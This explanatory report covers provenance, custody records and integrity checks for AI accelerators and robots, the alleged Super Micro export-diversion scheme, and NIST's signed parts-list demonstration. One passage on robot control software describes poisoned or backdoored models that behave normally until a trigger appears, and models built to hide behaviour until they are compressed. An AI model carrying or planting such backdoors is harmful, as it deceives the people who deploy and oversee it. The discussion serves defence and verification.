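# Provenance and Chain of Custody for AI Accelerators and Robots

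## How accelerators and robots change hands, and what the records claim

AI accelerators, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) in AI data centres, are chips built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. An accelerator's provenance is its recorded origin and the history of changes to it. Its chain of custody is the record of who held it, during what period, and how it passed to the next holder. Both terms also apply to robots.

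Governments, AI laboratories and ordinary buyers want these records for different reasons. The United States requires a licence to export the most capable accelerators to China and several other countries, so its officials care where each chip ends up. Laboratories run very valuable models on the chips and worry that someone may have altered the hardware before delivery. A company that buys a robot lets a machine with cameras, a radio and motors onto its premises. But in *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Diamond, Grayson and colleagues (2022) observed that organisations typically accept a delivered device's history without using any technology to verify it.

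### An accelerator from design to resale

NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI accelerators, relies on outside suppliers for every phase of manufacture, according to its *2026 Annual Report* (2026). Each of its GPUs therefore passes through several companies before anyone sells it.

The GPU begins as a circuit description that engineers write in code and turn into a physical layout. Chip designers often add ready-made circuit blocks from other companies. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) counts these companies among the parties in the supply chain. A foundry, either TSMC or Samsung, then makes the silicon wafers. A malicious change to the circuitry during design or manufacture is called a hardware Trojan. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) warn that a backdoor introduced during manufacturing bypasses all other security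 mechanisms. Their warning appears in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for AI facilities that must withstand the most capable states.

The GPU also needs fast memory, which NVIDIA buys from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, TSMC packages the processor and memory stacks together by placing them side by side on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon. This combines silicon from two or three companies into a single part that later holders can't easily take apart to inspect. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble, test and package the final products. Testing requires deep access to a chip, and *Security Enclave Architecture* names the testing facility as a party that could reverse-engineer the design.

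Up to this point little separates one GPU from the next of the same model. Key provisioning gives it an identity. Equipment in the factory burns values into fuses, which are memory cells that accept writing only once, and the chip acquires a device identity key, a secret key unique to it with which it signs statements about itself. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, written for manufacturers that build an open-source security block into their chips, lists the fuse values and an identity certificate as the things they must install before the device becomes fully operational. An attacker at this stage has no need to touch the circuitry. As Samuel (2026), in *Why Does Every Chiplet Supply Chain Need a Chain of Custody?*, points out, stolen provisioning keys or replaced firmware can permanently undermine the finished system. (Firmware is the low-level software stored in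 a device that starts it and controls its hardware.)

Server makers mount the GPU on a board, add processors, disks and network cards, load more firmware and attach serial-number labels. Custody gets harder to follow once the server enters distribution. Two direct customers accounted for 22% and 14% of NVIDIA's revenue in fiscal 2026, but many of the eventual users buy through server makers, system integrators and distributors, sometimes several in a row, so the buyer recorded in NVIDIA's sales ledger is often an intermediary. An export licence can add another stop. In February 2026 the US government let NVIDIA ship small quantities of its H200 GPU to specific customers in China, on condition that the chips first be inspected in the United States.

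A careful buyer tests hardware on arrival, before installing it. Thiergart and colleagues propose that laboratories check a sample of accelerators to confirm that the host computer cannot read the accelerator's protected memory, that the chip's signed reports are valid, and that the chip rejects firmware without a proper signature. They also call for X-ray examination, material analysis and electrical testing of critical parts, before first use and periodically afterwards.

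Over years of operation, technicians update firmware, swap failed boards and move servers between halls. If nobody records a swap, the server no longer matches its original papers. Resale then transfers the hardware to holders the maker has never dealt with. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) cites reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres. The chips on such a card can be genuine even though their maker never sold the rebuilt card.

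### What a robot adds

A four-legged inspection robot goes through the same stages, but with more suppliers. Its maker buys motors, gearboxes, a battery, cameras and a main computer, assembles them, loads software and ships the robot to a dealer.

If a robot's main computer is a Jetson, a small module that NVIDIA sells for such machines, the robot maker or a contractor burns the module's fuses on its own production line. In *Factory Secure Key and Expansion Key Provisioning*, NVIDIA acknowledges that a factory floor may not be very secure, and recommends encrypting the fuse data with a shared key. The robot maker keeps this key on a protected server, and the chip holds it in read-only memory. Line workers then handle only encrypted data, but whoever administers the server can still decide what goes into the fuses.

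A robot of this type usually has twelve powered joints, and each has a motor controller, a small board with its own processor and firmware. A check of the main computer's firmware covers these boards only if the maker designed it to. A replaced or badly calibrated camera or joint sensor changes what the robot does even when its software stays the same. The radio lets someone alter software without opening the case, so an intact seal does not show that the software is unaltered.

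Most connected robots come with a cloud account. The vendor's server may hold the most complete record of the robot's owner, location and software, and may also be able to send the robot updates or commands. An owner who sells the robot has to transfer the account separately. A seller who keeps the account may still have remote access to a robot in someone else's building.

Robots legitimately change after delivery because they receive frequent updates, so a useful integrity record lists the versions the maker has authorised and includes proof that the robot runs one of them. Attackers also target the update channel. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), which reviews AI systems in general rather than robots, counts insecure update mechanisms among the main weaknesses of systems in operation.

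Learned control software is the hardest part to vouch for. Much of a modern robot's behaviour comes from a trained model, a file of numbers called parameters. Smith and Ingram explain that an attacker can edit the parameters directly, or poison the training so that the model behaves normally until a trigger appears. In one experiment they describe, a yellow square on a stop sign made a model read the sign as a speed-limit sign. Developers also shrink models to fit small computers, and researchers have built models whose hidden behaviour appears only after the shrinking. A record of the model the developer tested therefore does not cover the smaller file the robot runs.

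### Five separate claims

A record about an accelerator or a robot can make any of five claims:

- Origin: who made the item.
- Identity: which individual item it is.
- Integrity: that it is unchanged since a given moment.
- Change history: what changed, and who changed it.
- Custody: who holds the item, and where.

People often conflate a device's origin with its custody. NIST's definition of provenance, for example, covers origin, changes and ownership together. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes many of this field's standards, suggests that a cloud company ask whether an approved vendor made a device, whether it passed through the supply chain as expected and whether it is in the right data centre. These questions cover both origin and custody, which need different evidence.

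A GPU's custody record can be false even when its records of origin, identity and integrity are all true. This happens if NVIDIA made the GPU, itKeeps its own key and untouched firmware, and an exporter declared it for a data centre in one country but it now runs in another. Integrity can also fail while custody is in order, as when a dealer delivers a robot to the right customer, on the right day and with the right serial number, after a warehouse worker has loaded altered firmware onto it.

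The claimed origin of hardware can be false even when its chain of custody is intact. Diamond and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a company buys replacement servers from a reseller it has used before, and the reseller's technicians help install them. The servers run 25% slower than the old ones and start contacting foreign addresses. The reseller investigates and finds counterfeit components in the servers and in its own warehouse stock. The delivery papers from the reseller to the customer could have been completely accurate without revealing the counterfeits.

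### Hashes, signatures and roots of trust

Several technical terms come up wherever someone tries to prove one of these claims.

A hash is a short, fixed-length number that a formula computes from a file of any size. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and for a good formula, nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash. Two parties can therefore check whether their files are identical by comparing hashes.

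A digital signature is a number that the holder of a secret key computes from a statement. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the statement was signed with the secret key and that nobody has altered it since.

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular company, person or device. Certificates form chains. In the chain NVIDIA describes for one of its network switches, a top authority certifies an identity authority at headquarters, which certifies authorities for the manufacturing facilities, which certify the individual devices.

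In a measured start-up, each piece of software computes the hash of the next piece before running it, and a protected part of the device stores the result. Each stored hash is a measurement, and the reference value is the measurement the maker says a correct device should report. A related check, secure boot, refuses to run software whose signature is wrong. Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes this check on an NVIDIA GPU. The driver gives a security processor the firmware's location, hash, public key and signature, and the processor authenticates the firmware before starting it.

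A root of trust is the small part of a device that is trusted without being checked, and all the device's other security checks rely on it. NVIDIA's *Understanding Security* describes it as start-up code in read-only memory and the fuses that NVIDIA programs.

In attestation, a device sends a signed report of its identity and measurements to a remote party, which compares it with reference values. A GPU can report its state to a customer this way. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a network processor that keeps one certificate from the factory in write-protected memory and generates others at each start-up, so that its report can be traced back to production. Samuel, writing for Cadence, which sells security circuits for chips, claims that attestation can also demonstrate who owned a chip throughout manufacturing. This claim goes too far,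 because a chip can report its key and firmware but cannot detect who owns it. The reliability of an ownership history depends on the entries that each holder signed.

A signature shows who vouched for a statement, but not whether the statement is true. If a factory clerk enters the wrong memory supplier and the factory signs the list, the signature is valid and the list is wrong. A thief with the factory's key can produce signatures that pass every check. The Trusted Computing Group likewise holds that hashes mean little until someone ties them to an audit of the software behind them. If a state compels a cloud company to install compromised software, a matching hash confirms only that the compromised software is in place. A public log of released software stops an operator from hiding a malicious version, but it does not guarantee that anyone has read the code.

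### Binding a record to an object

The tools above protect records, but a record about a physical object is no more reliable than the link between the record and the object, which is called binding.

A serial number sticker ties a machine to its records only weakly, because anyone with access and a little time can move it to another machine. Every document that cites the serial number then describes the wrong machine. US prosecutors allege that people moved stickers this way in the Super Micro case.

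A fused key ties an identity to a chip far more securely, because a forger has to extract the secret from the silicon or copy it during provisioning. The key also survives resale. *Device Provisioning*, from the open-source security chip project OpenTitan, specifies that the maker's identity is set once, at manufacture, and the owner's in a separate stage. But the key identifies only the chip, not the board or building around it, and a response received over a network could come from a chip in another country. A genuine key also doesn't rule out tampering, since a GPU with a hardware Trojan can still sign with one.

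Some designs derive the secret from the object's own irregularities. *Security Enclave Architecture* proposes a chip identifier that comes from a circuit meant to be unique and impossible to clone. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* applies a similar idea to enclosures, using tiny manufacturing differences to generate a key that can't be recovered after tampering. This goes beyond ordinary tamper evidence, where opening a seal leaves a detectable trace but the device keeps working.

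An image of a chip's circuitry records its physical structure, which a key does not cover. An examiner can compare the image with the design to look for additions. But every good chip of one model has the same layout, so the image is strong evidence about integrity but does little to identify the individual chip. It also covers only the specimen the examiner imaged.

### Who could falsify what

An insider is a person or organisation whose legitimate role gives access to the item, its records or its signing keys, and what the insider can do depends on that role. Diamond and colleagues list the "subverted insider" among the threats, as one way altered components reach an organisation.

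| Insider | What they can alter in the object | What they can alter in its records |
|---|---|---|
| Designer, including suppliers of circuit blocks and trainers of a robot's control model | Circuits, start-up code, model parameters | Design files and the reference values that others later compare against |
| Foundry or packaging worker | Circuitry, memory, fuse settings; can also make extra copies | Production counts, test results, batch records |
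| Holder of signing keys | Nothing by hand, but can make devices accept altered firmware | Certificates, signed firmware releases, signed parts lists |
| Assembler or distributor | Boards, drives, motor controllers, factory-loaded firmware, labels | Serial-number lists, shipping papers, the customer's name |
| Operator or technician | Firmware version, settings, replacement parts, location | Maintenance logs, inventories, location reports |
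| Inspector | Seals, and any part within reach during the inspection | Choice of sample, photographs, the inspection report |

The designer and the key holder can do the widest damage, since one altered design or one bad signature affects every copy of a product. A distributor can usually affect only the units in its warehouse. The designer can also make every altered device pass the comparison by providing a reference value that describes the altered firmware.

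Vetting and shared control reduce the risk. Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of staff vetting, requiring two people to authorise critical operations, and a two-person rule in the most sensitive areas. They leave open whether private companies can vet people well enough without government help. Splitting the roles between companies also helps. The Trusted Computing Group notes that collusion is less likely when the chip vendor and the cloud operator are different firms, but that cloud companies increasingly make their own chips. Robots can concentrate the roles even more, because one company may design the machine, assemble it, sign its firmware, run the cloud account and do the repairs.

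## The Super Micro case: serial-number labels and dummy servers

Super Micro Computer, a Californian company, builds NVIDIA's GPUs into servers for AI data centres. On 19 March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against three people connected with the company. They accuse the three of sending servers to China without the export licences that US law requires, and of using false papers, moved labels and replica servers to make it look as if the machines had stayed in Southeast Asia.

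Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Super Micro, sat on its board and was its senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself.

### What Sun has admitted and what remains alleged

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters story based on a court filing. He admitted four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The charges announced in March did not include obstruction, so prosecutors must have added it later.

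The plea settles Sun's guilt on those counts but proves nothing against the other two men, and the news reports list the counts without the facts Sun described to the judge. Most of the detail below is therefore still allegation. It comes largely from the U.S. Department of Justice press release that accompanied the indictment, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, which carries a warning to treat every fact in it as an allegation.

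Two days after Sun's plea, Constantin (2026) reported in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Liaw had pleaded not guilty and Chang had not appeared in court. Prosecutors say Chang lives in Taiwan and remains at large.

The date of Sun's guilty plea is much better supported as 8 October than as 12 November. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, published on 1 December 2026, refers to a plea agreement of 12 November, but several outlets had reported the plea a month earlier. The November date may belong to a later document, or it may be a mistake.

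Liaw's trial date is less certain. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* put the trial on 2 November 2026. EconoTimes later wrote that Liaw was due in court on 3 May 2027, without specifying a trial. Neither outlet cites a court order, so even the newer May date should be treated as provisional. Both give 8 September 2027 for Sun's sentencing. EconoTimes adds that Sun must provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask, which could make him a witness against Liaw.

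Super Micro maintains that the defendants deceived it. In August 2026, as Gerut (2026) reported in *Fortune*, the company announced that a board-led investigation had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme. Because the finding is limited to current managers, it does not cover Liaw, who had resigned from the board in March.

### The alleged route to China

Prosecutors call the Southeast Asian buyer Company-1. They allege that Liaw and Chang directed its executives to order servers as if the company would use them itself. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. Company-1 then allegedly had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. Tom's Hardware reports that Company-1 was Thai and that the servers went to Alibaba, the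 Chinese technology group. Alibaba denies receiving them, and the Justice Department's press release identifies neither company.

According to the account of the indictment in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China* (Gerut, 2026), the buyer was Super Micro's eleventh-largest customer in fiscal 2024, with $99.7 million of purchases. By the end of 2025, its total purchases had reached about $2.5 billion. In January 2025, with new US export restrictions due on 13 May, Liaw allegedly texted a Company-1 executive, "We need to speed these up before May 13!"

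Prosecutors value everything Company-1 bought between 2024 and 2025 at $2.5 billion, a figure news reports often give as the value of the smuggled servers. Prosecutors say "massive quantities" of those purchases went to China, but the only amount they specify is at least $510 million, for servers diverted between late April and mid-May 2025, around the deadline in Liaw's text.

Super Micro's compliance staff noticed the growth. They put holds on shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a reading of the indictment. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted, and that Chang helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases. If prosecutors are right, the staff were suspicious enough to act, and more senior colleagues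 undermined them. A commentator quoted by Fortune (2026), however, concluded that the compliance function had apparently failed to detect the scheme.

### Two audits and a federal inspection

The first audit began in late 2024. Gerut writes that Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, a Super Micro employee, to carry it out.

Super Micro scheduled a more rigorous audit for August 2025. Prosecutors say that by then the real servers had gone to China, and that Sun and Chang filled Company-1's warehouses with non-working replicas in Super Micro boxes. Sun allegedly planned for about 100 people, forklift operators, meals and a shuttle bus between the hotel and the warehouse. Gerut mentions hundreds of dummies at this audit, while the Justice Department refers to thousands over the whole scheme.

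The auditor may not have seen the staged servers in person. Prosecutors allege that a member of Super Micro's compliance staff was elsewhere, enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for. Sun sent him photographs and videos of the servers, according to the California broadcaster KION's account of the indictment.

Sun, who had staged the display, then texted Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Liaw allegedly replied "That's spectacular!" and was placing new orders within days. According to EconoTimes, Super Micro's compliance team also recorded a count of 2,107. It is unclear how many of those units were dummies.

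In December 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export licensing, sent its own officer to check that Company-1 still had the servers. Prosecutors say surveillance footage, which EconoTimes dates to 18 December, shows Sun and another broker preparing for the visit by unboxing dummies, using a hair dryer to loosen and reattach labels and serial-number stickers, and packing the dummies back into Super Micro's boxes. When the officer arrived, Sun allegedly introduced himself as "Michael" from Company-1's law firm and answered the officer's questions.

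The source of the stickers is uncertain. Tom's Hardware reports that workers took them off real servers. The Justice Department says only that they were removed and attached to boxes and dummies. By its account, the real servers had left months earlier. The stickers could have been originals kept back before shipment, or copies. An inspector comparing serial numbers with a sales list would have had trouble telling the difference.

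The footage is the strongest public evidence in the case. The Justice Department has released stills from it, and unlike the sales papers, it doesn't depend on what the defendants wrote for an auditor. It doesn't show where the real servers went, so prosecutors rely on other evidence to establish that, including encrypted messages that allegedly discuss delivery locations in China.

### Who falsified each record

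Almost every record that Super Micro or the government might have consulted gave the wrong answer, if the allegations are true.

| Record | What a reader would take from it | Alleged falsification | Insider responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | Company-1 wants the servers for itself | The real customers were in China | Company-1 executives, directed by Liaw and Chang |
| End-user statement | Company-1 will be the final user | False documents and messages supported the claim | The defendants and Company-1 executives |
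| Lease | Company-1 has room for the servers | The lease agreements were false | Chang, with others |
| Shipping paper | The servers' journey ends at Company-1 | The servers travelled on to China in unmarked boxes | Company-1, in consultation with the defendants |
| Label | This box holds the server with this number | The box held a replica | Sun and a second broker |
| Headcount | The servers are still in the warehouse | Replicas stood in for them, and an auditor stayed away | Sun and Chang, helped by the absent auditor |
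| Interview | The buyer's lawyers confirm the story | Sun gave a false name and role | Sun |

Super Micro did deliver servers to Company-1, so the shipping papers for that leg, including any delivery receipt, may have been accurate. The claim that Company-1 was the final destination was false.

The purchase order, end-user statement and lease all came from people who wanted the sale approved. The same group could write all three, so an auditor learnt very little from finding that they agreed. The headcount should have been better evidence because someone had to visit the site to do it. But Company-1 controlled the building and allegedly paid for the auditor's entertainment, while Chang managed access to the site.

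According to the allegations, Sun handled the stickers and the replicas, while Liaw was in a position to press for the release of shipments that compliance staff had stopped. Better paperwork does little to stop an executive who can overrule the staff who review it.

Super Micro had been prosecuted over a similar route before. In 2006, Gerut writes, it pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran in six shipments through a distributor in Dubai between 2001 and 2003. It paid a $150,000 criminal fine and set up an in-house export-control programme. Prosecutors did not charge Liaw in that case.

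### What a powered-on check would have shown

The dummies were non-working replicas, so an honest inspector could have exposed them without cryptography by choosing a few boxes, opening them and plugging in the contents.

A check of each GPU's device identity key would have gone further. The inspector has the GPU sign a fresh random number, which shows that a genuine NVIDIA chip produced the signature, and then looks up whether that particular chip belongs in the server whose serial number is on the box. Moving a serial-number label to another server would not defeat this check. It would also catch substitutions that pass a simple power test, such as a working server with cheaper GPUs inside, or one genuine server moved between three warehouses so that the inspector counts it three times.

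The lookup requires a list that ties every GPU to a server and every server to a buyer. Super Micro is the obvious company to keep this list because it assembles the servers. But prosecutors allege that one of its founders took part in the scheme, and someone in that position might get entries changed. A copy filed with NVIDIA or BIS before each shipment would be harder to alter.

An inspector also needs to be present for the check. An auditor who accepts photographs of servers might also accept a spreadsheet of made-up results. Signed answers are much harder to fake if the auditor chooses the random numbers, but the real GPUs in China could still supply valid answers to a remote auditor. The test is therefore best done on site, with the machines disconnected from any network.

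Unpacking and powering up 2,107 servers would take a long time because each needs a suitable electricity supply and cooling, so inspectors would probably test a sample. They could also have asked why so many servers were in boxes. Company-1 was supposedly buying them for its own use, and a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on AI servers normally wants them running. Seeing the servers running in a data centre, with matching electricity consumption, would have been better evidence than counting them in a warehouse.

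A check of this kind cannot show where a GPU will be after the inspector leaves. Company-1 could have kept genuine servers for the inspection and shipped them the next day, and each server would have passed. Detecting that would take repeat visits or ongoing location checks. In the scheme that prosecutors describe, the servers left before the audit, so a proper test in August 2025 would have come too late for the $510 million worth of servers diverted that spring, though it could still have stopped the orders that followed.

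### The other smuggling cases

In a related set of prosecutions in Houston, labels disguised valuable GPUs as something else, whereas the labels in the Super Micro case allegedly made worthless boxes look like servers.

*Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a sworn statement by a BIS agent, describes a network that bought NVIDIA GPUs through straw purchasers, buyers who hide the real customer. The network told sellers that the goods were for customers in the United States or in places such as Taiwan and Thailand. Workers at US warehouses replaced NVIDIA's labels with ones bearing the name SANDKYAN, which Fox believes to be a fake company. The export papers described the GPUs as "adapters", "adapter modules" or "contactor controllers". An undercover agent watched the relabelling at a New Jersey warehouse in May 2025, and BIS then detained the goods.

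The smugglers believed that the undercover agent had stolen the shipment, and one of them offered $1 million for its release. He insisted on an inspection before paying, so the network sent six people to examine the GPUs. Benlin Yuan, the head of a Virginia IT company, allegedly helped organise the inspectors and agreed to make sure they did not mention China. Fox also alleges that Yuan helped prepare a false story for BIS about the final customer. A key check would have exposed the false SANDKYAN labels immediately, because the chips under them were still NVIDIA's. But someone would have had to open the boxes first, and a customs form that lists adapters gives an officer little reason to do so.

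Houston defendant Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling. The US attorney described the company as a shell with virtually no assets, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* adds that Hsu personally inspected chips in North Carolina, then sent shipping papers that falsely described them as computer servers. The chips went to Singapore and then to Hong Kong. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of his chips reached China.

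Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people on 24 August 2026. They allege that 74 of 130 servers containing NVIDIA's B300 GPU entered China, according to EconoTimes. A partial diversion is harder to detect than the wholesale replacement alleged against Sun. If the buyer kept the other 56 servers, it could show an inspector dozens of genuine machines that would pass any identity check. The inspector would need to choose serial numbers from the sales list and ask to see those servers, instead of testing whichever ones the buyer brings out.

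The methods alleged in the newest US case are familiar. Greg Lui, who owns a technology company near Los Angeles, was arrested on 1 October 2026 after an FBI investigation. In *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), the U.S. Department of Justice accuses him of using false paperwork and shipments through third countries to send more than $300 million worth of servers to China. In a Tampa case, prosecutors allege that a firm called Janford Realtor acted as the buyer of GPUs bound for China. EconoTimes reports that the firm had never completed a property deal. Even a basic check of its business might have raised doubts.

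### What NVIDIA has said about diversion

NVIDIA supplied the GPUs in the Super Micro case but is not a defendant. Prosecutors describe a deception aimed at Super Micro's compliance staff and the US government. NVIDIA's sales records would name Company-1 only if Super Micro had given NVIDIA the name.

Political pressure on NVIDIA grew during the autumn. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced licence requirements for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for buyers headquartered in the United States. On 30 November NVIDIA said it would create a compliance post reporting to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and to the board. EconoTimes reported that Huang was due at a House session on 1 December and at a Senate hearing on export controls on 3 December.

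A compliance officer with direct access to the board is harder for a sales executive to overrule, as Liaw allegedly did at Super Micro. The officer would still depend on server makers to learn who the end users are. Prosecutors say that information was already false when Super Micro received it.

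## The NIST demonstration: signed lists of a server's parts

Anyone who wants to catch a swapped part needs a trustworthy list of what the machine should contain. NIST's 2022 guide *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (SP 1800-34) demonstrates how a maker can produce such a list and how a buyer can check a machine against it. Diamond and colleagues built a prototype in a NIST laboratory with hardware from Dell, HP Inc., Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), Intel and Seagate. It covers laptops and general-purpose servers, and none of the equipment they describe is an AI accelerator.

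### From the factory to the buyer's check

Engineers call the signed list a platform certificate. It records a computer's components as they left the factory and ties them to that computer's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that holds secret keys. A hardware bill of materials is any list of a product's parts and their suppliers, signed or not.

The process has six steps:

1. After assembly, factory software reads the computer's components and records details such as manufacturer, model and serial number.
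2. The software adds the identity of the TPM's endorsement key, a secret key that comes with the chip. The TPM's supplier generates this key, so the system also relies on that company.
3. The maker signs the whole record. For its laptops, Dell does this with a hardware security module, a hardened device that stores signing keys inside the factory.
4. The buyer obtains the certificate, either from the computer itself or from a website.
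5. The buyer's software checks that the signature traces back to the maker and that the computer contains the right TPM.
6. The software reads the components again and compares them with the list.

Dell's server differs slightly because its list is tied mainly to the management controller, a small separate computer that administrators use to run the server remotely. Dell's tool challenges the controller to prove that it holds the right secret key. If this check fails, the tool reports a failure without comparing any parts.

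| Hardware | Where the buyer gets the signed record | Software that checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Dell Latitude laptops | The laptop's disk | HIRS, from the US National Security Agency (NSA) |
| HP EliteBook laptops | The laptop's disk | HIRS |
| Lenovo and HP laptops that Intel contributed | Intel's website | Intel Transparent Supply Chain |
| Server with an Intel board | Intel's website | Intel Transparent Supply Chain |
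| Dell PowerEdge R650 server | The management controller | Dell Secured Component Verification |
| HPE ProLiant DL360 server | The management controller | HPE Platform Certificate Verification Tool |
| Three Seagate 18-terabyte drives | The drive's firmware | Intel's tools, with additions by Seagate |

To check the Dell and HP laptops, the team started each one over the network in the laboratory's own copy of Linux, so the check did not rely on anything on the delivered disk. Intel's laptop check ran inside the laptop's own Windows system, where altered system software could interfere with it. Diamond and colleagues excluded changes to the operating system from the project's scope.

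### What the tests detected

The project had three scenarios: creating the certificate, checking a computer on delivery, and checking it again during use. The laboratory generated the certificates for the Dell and HP laptops itself in the first phase, but in the second phase both companies contributed laptops with certificates from the factory.

To test whether the Intel system would catch a substitution, the team gave it the parts file of a different computer and, separately, the wrong platform certificate. The check failed both times, as it should have. The team tested HIRS on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. They ran the delivery check and then changed the virtual hardware, and the monitoring system reported an error.

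The team also removed the cover of an HP laptop, which locked itself until an administrator unlocked it. When the team simulated a series of unauthorised attempts to change the laptop's firmware settings, it disabled that route until the next restart. A scanner from Eclypsium, a firmware security company, detected ordinary firmware updates on laptops in use.

All the component swaps were simulated. The guide does not describe anyone physically replacing a part to test the software, and it reports no failed checks on the three servers. The tests are good evidence that the software detects mismatches between two sets of data, but an attacker would try to make the data match. Diamond and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis was not a comprehensive test or a red-team exercise, in which specialists try to break the system.

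### A serial number that does not match

Suppose a buyer checks a new server that should contain two memory modules. The software produces this comparison, with invented serial numbers:

| Part | Signed list | Read from the server | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPM endorsement key | E-5520 | E-5520 | Match |
| Main board | B-20718 | B-20718 | Match |
| Memory module, slot 1 | M-4471 | M-4471 | Match |
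| Memory module, slot 2 | M-4472 | M-9035 | Mismatch |
| Network card | N-1183 | N-1183 | Match |

The signature is valid and the TPM is the right one, so the buyer has the correct list for this server. But the module in slot 2 is not the one the factory recorded. A thief may have swapped the original for a cheaper module, an attacker may have installed the replacement, or a reseller may have replaced a faulty module without telling anyone.

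An authorised repair also produces a mismatch, because the signed list still describes the server as it left the factory. The software cannot distinguish a permitted change from an unpermitted one. Every later check will report the mismatch until someone updates the list.

The project tried three ways of updating the signed list when a computer's parts change. With HIRS, the computer's owner can issue a delta certificate, a signed record of the change that refers to the original certificate. With Intel's system, an administrator uploads the new configuration and Intel regenerates the certificate. For Dell servers, Dell's technicians update the list and Dell's signing authority signs it again.

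Each method lets some insider make a malicious swap look legitimate. Under Intel's method, the buyer's administrator could install a bad part, upload the new configuration and receive a valid certificate for it. Dell's method gives the ability to disguise a swap to Dell's technicians instead of the buyer's staff. A buyer can reduce the risk by requiring a second person to compare each update with a repair order and the removed part.

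### Parts the list misses

The comparison covers only parts that software can read. Diamond and colleagues list what Intel's tool scans: the main board, chassis, processor, memory, drives, power supplies, batteries, network devices and a few other items. GPUs are not on the list. Cables, voltage regulators and most small components on a circuit board have no electronic serial number, so someone could replace them without causing a mismatch.

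A part can also report a false identity. A memory module keeps its serial number in a small chip that an attacker can often rewrite, so a replacement can carry the original's number. Altered system firmware can give the checking software false details about other parts.

The Seagate drives are much harder to imitate because each one has its own secret key. Intel's tool sends the drive a challenge and checks the signed response against the drive's certificate. It then retrieves signed hashes of the drive's firmware and checks them against reference values from Seagate. The project team received these values directly, but Diamond and colleagues say makers should ideally publish them.

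The check can miss a part that was added rather than substituted for a listed one. A scan would normally detect an extra network card, but it may not detect a chip soldered onto the board to read passing signals. If it doesn't, the server passes because every listed part is still present.

A factory insider can defeat the system by installing a bad part before the software records the components. The bad part then becomes the expected one, and the buyer's check confirms that it is still there. Intel's process has a further weakness because Intel signs data that the computer maker's staff collect and upload, vouching for a record it didn't make. Even an accurate list can't reveal a hardware Trojan inside a listed chip.

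### Two reported attacks

In 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published a 2010 internal NSA document leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden. It describes NSA staff intercepting servers, routers and other network equipment being shipped to surveillance targets. The staff took the equipment to a secret location, installed implants, repacked it and sent it on. Photographs showed people opening a Cisco box. Cisco's chief executive protested to President Obama.

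The signed list suits this threat because the maker signs it before shipment and the buyer checks it afterwards. If the NSA had replaced a listed part without copying its serial number, the check would have detected the change. It would have missed an extra chip that did not report its presence, as well as altered firmware, because all the parts would still match the list.

The demonstration did include a firmware check, but it could miss an implant installed in transit. Eclypsium's scanner takes its baseline from the buyer's first scan, after delivery, so the implant would become part of the baseline unless the scanner recognised the firmware as suspicious for some other reason. Diamond and colleagues suggest that makers could supply signed firmware reference values, but leave this to future work. HP's laptop cover sensor has a similar gap. HP intends buyers to set it up on delivery, and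 it can't record that someone opened the laptop in transit unless HP's factory set it up beforehand.

The NSA also supplied HIRS, which it describes as a proof of concept unsuitable for production use. Buyers who worry about the NSA may not want to rely on HIRS, though they can inspect its public source code.

The other case is far more doubtful. In October 2018, Jordan Robertson and Michael Riley reported in *Bloomberg Businessweek* that Chinese operatives had placed tiny chips on Super Micro server boards at subcontractors' factories in China. The article, *The Big Hack*, relied on unnamed sources and claimed that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon.

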